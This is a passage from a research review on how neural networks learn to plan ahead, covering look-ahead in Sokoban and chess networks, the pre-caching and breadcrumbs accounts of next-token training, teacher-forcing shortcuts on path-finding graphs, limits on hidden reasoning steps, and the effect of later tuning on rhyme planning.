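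This account is unusually detailed, but it doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues examined their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint they trained new probes and counted how many more levels the network solved if it first stood still for five steps. The representations of future moves mostly formed early in this period, and the benefit from extra time appeared along with them. Extra time helped the network solve levels at the same checkpoints where extra computation improved its internal plan.

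We would expect this timing if the plans produce the benefit, but it is weak evidence on its own because many abilities improve together early in training. The evidence for a causal link comes mainly from the interventions in the trained network.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the competition between directions instead. Let $s$ be the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and $c$ the average weight to the channels for other directions. Their measure is

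$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

The measure went from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through a training run of 2 billion. It is +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, however small they are, so weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same score as 0.5 and −0.2, roughly their final values. The right signs appeared early and quickly, but the competition kept getting stronger long afterwards.

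Planning may be able to start early here because even a partial mechanism is useful. A kernel that extends a route by one square helps with any box close to a target, and the network applies the same kernel at every square and every tick. Four more networks trained from different random starts developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

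### Looking ahead in chess

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally searches through many possible continuations, but they examined only the network that suggests moves, which processes each position in a single pass. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

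They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. To test whether the network represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's, they used activation patching on one square at a time, replacing its state with the one from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in either move or the alteration, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

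One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from that square to the square where the first move ends. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The set of puzzles was heavily weighted towards sacrifices like the knight's, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) confirmed that the mechanism depends on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less in other puzzles. Cruz also found effects from the player's third move and weak signs of the fourth. In puzzles with two good lines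 of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one line.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can represent the right plan and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the chess network's final move-selecting step to its state after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not after the final one. The network still looked ahead in these positions. Cutting the same attention weight lowered the chance of the correct move, and probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

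The late layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quiet, safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the correct move in 72% of these puzzles. That supports their explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the plan. But with the same steering, the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved, so the steering must do more than remove an override. Some of the gain may come simply from more aggressive play, which puzzles reward.

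The training objective did not cause these mistakes. The network learns to match the moves that a search favours, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. The network had probably seen few positions like these, and it applied a pattern of play that works in ordinary games.

### What differs from language models

The Sokoban network learns from the consequences of its moves, and a bad push can prevent it from earning the 10 points for finishing. A language model, at least in its main phase of training, learns to predict the next word of existing text, and it is less obvious why that should favour planning. The Sokoban network also repeatedly applies the same weights to a plan that stays in the same channels. In a language model each layer has its own weights, so a mechanism that extends a plan in one layer isn't automatically available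 in the next.

The chess network, by contrast, chooses a move in one pass through 15 different layers, and it learned by imitating search results produced with an earlier network, not directly from winning. Look-ahead can therefore arise without repeated steps or a direct reward. However, the search results already reflected the consequences of later moves, so training on them teaches look-ahead more directly than training on ordinary text does.

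Both games have a fixed board, which may mainly help the researchers. Each future move belongs to a particular square, so they know where to look for it and what the correct answer is. A line of verse has no such squares, and Ma and Rui found that a model doesn't necessarily use the places where a probe can read the coming rhyme.

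## Why would learning to predict the next word produce planning?

The main phase of training scores a language model at every token only on the probability it gave to the next one. Gemma-3-27B nevertheless stores a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and uses it later, even though the rhyme hardly helps predict the next token, because almost any word could begin the second line. It learns to do this partly because attention lets an error at a later word change, during training, what the model computes at an earlier one.

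### How a later word trains an earlier token

For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, training minimises a sum with one term per position:

$$L = \sum_{i} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Each term covers one prediction, but that prediction depends on everything the attention heads read from earlier tokens. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine separate the effects by imagining that the model has its own copy of the weights at each position, $\theta_i$ at position $i$. The gradient then splits into two sums:

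$$\nabla L = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second changes the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction at a later position $j$, so it can reward storing information before the model needs it.

An invented example shows when they win. Suppose a rhyme feature has activity $s$ at the line break, and the last word of the second line is a choice between two words. A head with attention weight $\alpha$ reads the feature and raises the right word's score, relative to the other's, by $5\alpha s$. If $p$ is the probability of the right word, the loss there changes with $s$ at the rate

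$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = -5\alpha\,(1-p)$$

Before the feature exists, $s$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.5. With an attention weight of 0.6, the rate is −1.5. Suppose also that storing the rhyme takes up room the model could have used to predict the next word, which adds 0.2 to the loss per unit. The total is −1.3, so training strengthens the feature. With an attention weight of 0.02, the rate is only −0.05 and the total is +0.15, so training suppresses the feature. This is again the problem of two links in series, but here the first link can also raise the loss until the second is strong enough.

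The model can learn some planning from the loss on the next word alone. When Qwen-3 14B is given "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "an", and representing "accountant" helps the model predict "an" rather than "a". A rhyme stored at a line break is harder to explain this way, since it mostly helps predict a word several words later.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model's states can also contain information about later words without any reward for storing it. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why this information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next word also happen to help predict later ones.

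To tell them apart, they trained models without the second sum. In this "myopic" training, a later token can still read the states of earlier tokens, but its errors can't change how the model learns to compute those states. A normally trained model's advantage over a myopic one measures pre-caching.

The first test was a task that should require the model to prepare for later positions. At each position the model sees a random number and usually just has to repeat it. Occasionally it must instead apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. Calculating ten sines at once is too much for a small two-layer transformer, but calculating one at every position and adding them up later is easy. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. When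 the sum was needed only 1% of the time, any one sine had about a 90% chance of never being used, but the normal model still did far better, with an error of 0.096 against the myopic model's 1.10.

Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
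| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Using the earlier text lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 94% of that reduction. Preparing for later tokens also makes the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Another model, trained to use the normal model's stored states and predict only the next token, had a loss just 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

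The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that pre-caching matters more in larger models. But they started the Pythia runs from models already trained on the normal objective, so these runs don't show what a large model would become if it were trained myopically from the start.

### Newer tests split the gradient further

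Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position also tends to appear at positions where it doesn't help. For any state in the network, they split the gradient exactly into a direct part, from the next word's loss; a pre-cached part, from later losses that depend on that state; and a shared part, which doesn't pass through the state at all.

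They then retrained small models with the same random start and the same order of data, and recorded how much each part pushed a feature towards its final form. One model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, so the direct part should not push the model to represent them, and its influence on those squares was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached and shared parts both helped. The shared part had the larger estimate, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 9.9, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached part.

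Circuit sharing might also help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its ordinary "rabbit" feature when it plans to rhyme with that word. The model could learn the feature from texts about rabbits and only later start using it at the end of a line. Nobody has tested this for rhymes.

On simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss of tiny models from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues had found. The two studies used different texts, models and training methods. In Wu and colleagues' study, errors on later words could still train the matrices that attention heads use to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after those matrices, which would also make it harder for the heads to learn what to read. The larger increase is therefore not a clean measure of how much the models prepare for later words.

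In these models, pre-caching seems limited to certain kinds of information, judging by the features examined. Parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct part, and probes could read them about as well in myopic models. But pre-caching contributed to a feature for how far into the story a token was, which concerns the text's overall structure more than its grammar.

Rofin and colleagues also examined a finished model, Gemma 2 2B. They ablated one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and compared the change in later predictions with the change in the next one:

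$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in all later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

If an ablation changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later ones by 0.6 in total, $Q$ is 3. Features with unusually high or low values of $Q$ were more often about code and other formal structure. But when the researchers trained a linear map to predict words up to five tokens further ahead, it relied more on features with a low $Q$. So most of what such a map uses to predict later words seems to be breadcrumbs.

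This result is an average over ordinary text, where a few planning features would hardly show. Ma and Rui found that probes can read a coming rhyme in advance much more easily than an ordinary word. Breadcrumbs could explain most look-ahead, while pre-caching could explain the rarer cases, such as couplets, where a later word depends heavily on something specific.

### Training text that is already planned

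Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give a reason to expect less planning than the gradient alone would allow. During training, a model always receives the correct earlier words, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model has to predict "rabbit", the text already says "His hunger was like a starving". The writer has already set up the rhyme, so if the model would have chosen earlier words that made rhyming difficult, it never has to continue from them.

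This differs from the common complaint that small errors add up. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. But that calculation assumes that training produces a good next-word predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that for some tasks it doesn't.

One example is a graph in which several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model gets a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path from start to goal. If the start is 5, the goal is 8, and the list is 1→6, 5→2, 9→8, 4→1, 2→9, 5→4, the correct path is 5, 2, 9, 8.

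| Token to predict | Path so far, supplied in training | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8, or guess between 2 and 4 |
| 9 | 5, 2 | Find 2 in the list and copy what follows it |
| 8 | 5, 2, 9 | Find 9 in the list and copy what follows it |

Only the first choice requires looking ahead. The model quickly learns to copy the rest of the path, and after that it learns nothing from those tokens about how the path relates to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

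A wrong guess at the first token still adds to the loss, but the model has trouble learning from it. The model has to trace 8 back to 9 and 9 back to 2, and getting only some of the steps right leaves it no better than chance. If each step could be any of ten operations, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five, and only one combination in each case reduces the loss.

The experiments fit this account. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly. But in new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path only about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even though it didn't lead to the goal.

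Two changes to the training show that the task itself isn't too hard. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even those trained from scratch learned it. In the second test, the researchers replaced the supplied path with meaningless tokens, so the models had nothing to copy. This was often too difficult, but it worked on some easier graphs, where the models learned the later points first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same task, treats the second result as further evidence against teacher forcing but notes that the method did not work consistently.

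It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve conflicts from the preceding pages without learning to set them up, but they didn't test this. A couplet differs from their graphs because working out part of the answer already helps. Knowing the vowel of the rhyme improves the guess at the last word, and knowing the whole rhyme may help a little with the words before it. Even on graphs, next-word training doesn't always prevent look-ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the early states of their path-finding models contained information about later points whether the models had learned to predict one token at a time or several.

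### How many hidden steps can a model learn?

In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured how far this kind of learning can go. They used the same kind of graph but asked only for the first point on the correct path, so there were no later points for the copying shortcut to help with. They trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it no intermediate steps, so it had to discover the whole procedure from whether its final answers were right.

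| Model | Longest path learned |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | 5 steps |

The small transformer succeeded at three steps, so next-word training doesn't always fail on these graphs. It failed at four steps, which supports the other half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, since an all-or-nothing signal was enough to make it fail even without a shortcut. Extra layers or attention heads didn't help. The models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing. Then the small transformer either jumped to almost perfect accuracy or began memorising its training graphs.

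Models could solve longer paths than they could learn from directly. Models trained on five-step paths could solve paths of up to eight steps better than chance, though less reliably as the paths got longer. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A longer path only requires repeating the same operation, so a model that has found the operation can repeat it for a few more steps.

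Models therefore seem to learn longer plans by training on easier problems. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long searches managed at least 15 hidden steps. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps, after which the small transformer could do six steps internally on graphs with two paths.

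The five-step limit is less certain for the largest models. Because of the cost, GPT-4o trained on only 100 examples per setting, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it managed seven steps when given a few examples in the prompt and not allowed to write out its reasoning. The limit may be higher with more data or newer models.

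These steps count operations that depend on one another, not how many words ahead a model can plan. A rhyme stored eight words in advance may need only a few such operations, while a one-word answer can need many. Ordinary text is also more like the mixed training than the single-length training, because it contains easy and hard cases of most things. The results are a better guide to unwritten reasoning with many dependent steps, and Xu and colleagues think the limit justifies some confidence in monitoring what models write while they reason.

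### Does later training strengthen planning?

After learning from existing text, most models go through instruction tuning, in which they learn to follow requests. This often includes reinforcement learning, where the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for it. The earlier words are now the model's own, so failing to prepare has consequences. In a simple version, with $y$ the text it wrote, $R$ the reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward, training moves the weights in the direction

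$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R - \bar{R}) \sum_t \nabla \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning makes every word in a successful answer more likely, including those written long before the outcome was clear. Suppose two openings for a second line are equally common in the training text, but the model goes on to rhyme 90% of the time after one and 30% after the other. Next-word training keeps both at 50%. If a rhyme earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6, and reinforcement learning favours the first opening because it averages 0.9. But the model could learn this without planning, by preferring openings that are easy to rhyme from, whichever rhyme is needed.

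*What's the plan?* has the broadest comparison of models before and after tuning, covering both versions of every model it tested except Qwen3 32B. Tuned models rhymed more consistently and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. Steering at the end of a question also changed their answers more when either noun would fit.

All the rhyming measures rise and fall together, so some of this may just reflect that tuned models are better at recognising and completing a poem. However, the two sizes of Gemma that respond clearly to steering at the newline, 9B and 27B, do so in both their base and tuned versions. This suggests that the basic mechanism for keeping a rhyme there develops before instruction tuning.

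The coding tests by Nainani and colleagues also support this, since the base version of Gemma-2-2B could already plan, though less well than the tuned version. They selected tasks that the tuned version could solve, so the base version could only tie or do worse. Still, it did worse only on the planning tasks, which suggests that tuning helped with planning in particular. Tuning doesn't always help, since it slightly worsened Qwen-3's choice between "a" and "an".

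None of these comparisons separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the tuning. There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to strengthen planning, and the Sokoban network shows that rewards can produce planning in a game, but no one has directly measured how reinforcement learning affects planned words in a language model.

### Model size as a substitute for training time

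There also appears to be no study that follows a word-planning circuit through a language model's training checkpoints. Studies such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* instead compare finished models of different sizes. These comparisons show which models plan, but they are only weak evidence of how planning develops within a single model.

A small model that has finished training differs from a large model early in training. It has fewer layers and dimensions, and it may have learned a different method because the better one didn't fit. So the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model may never have gone through a stage with circuits like the "nascent" ones in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. It could have learned to write "an" before it had many planning features, or had the features long before anything used them.

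Among fully trained models, larger ones don't reliably plan more than smaller ones, as the newline tests on Gemma and Llama showed. The data, the model's design or the course of training must also matter, but we can't tell which by comparing models of different sizes.

The closest thing to a record of how planning develops during training comes from Rofin and colleagues, who followed the story-position feature in their tiny model. Pre-caching began to affect the feature only after a transition part-way through training, which they take as tentative evidence that a circuit using it was forming. Their method requires repeating the whole training run, which takes too much compute for large models, but steering and patching need only saved checkpoints. Researchers could use them to test when a rhyme stored in the first line begins to affect the end of the second, and whether the words leading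 up to that ending change at the same time or later.
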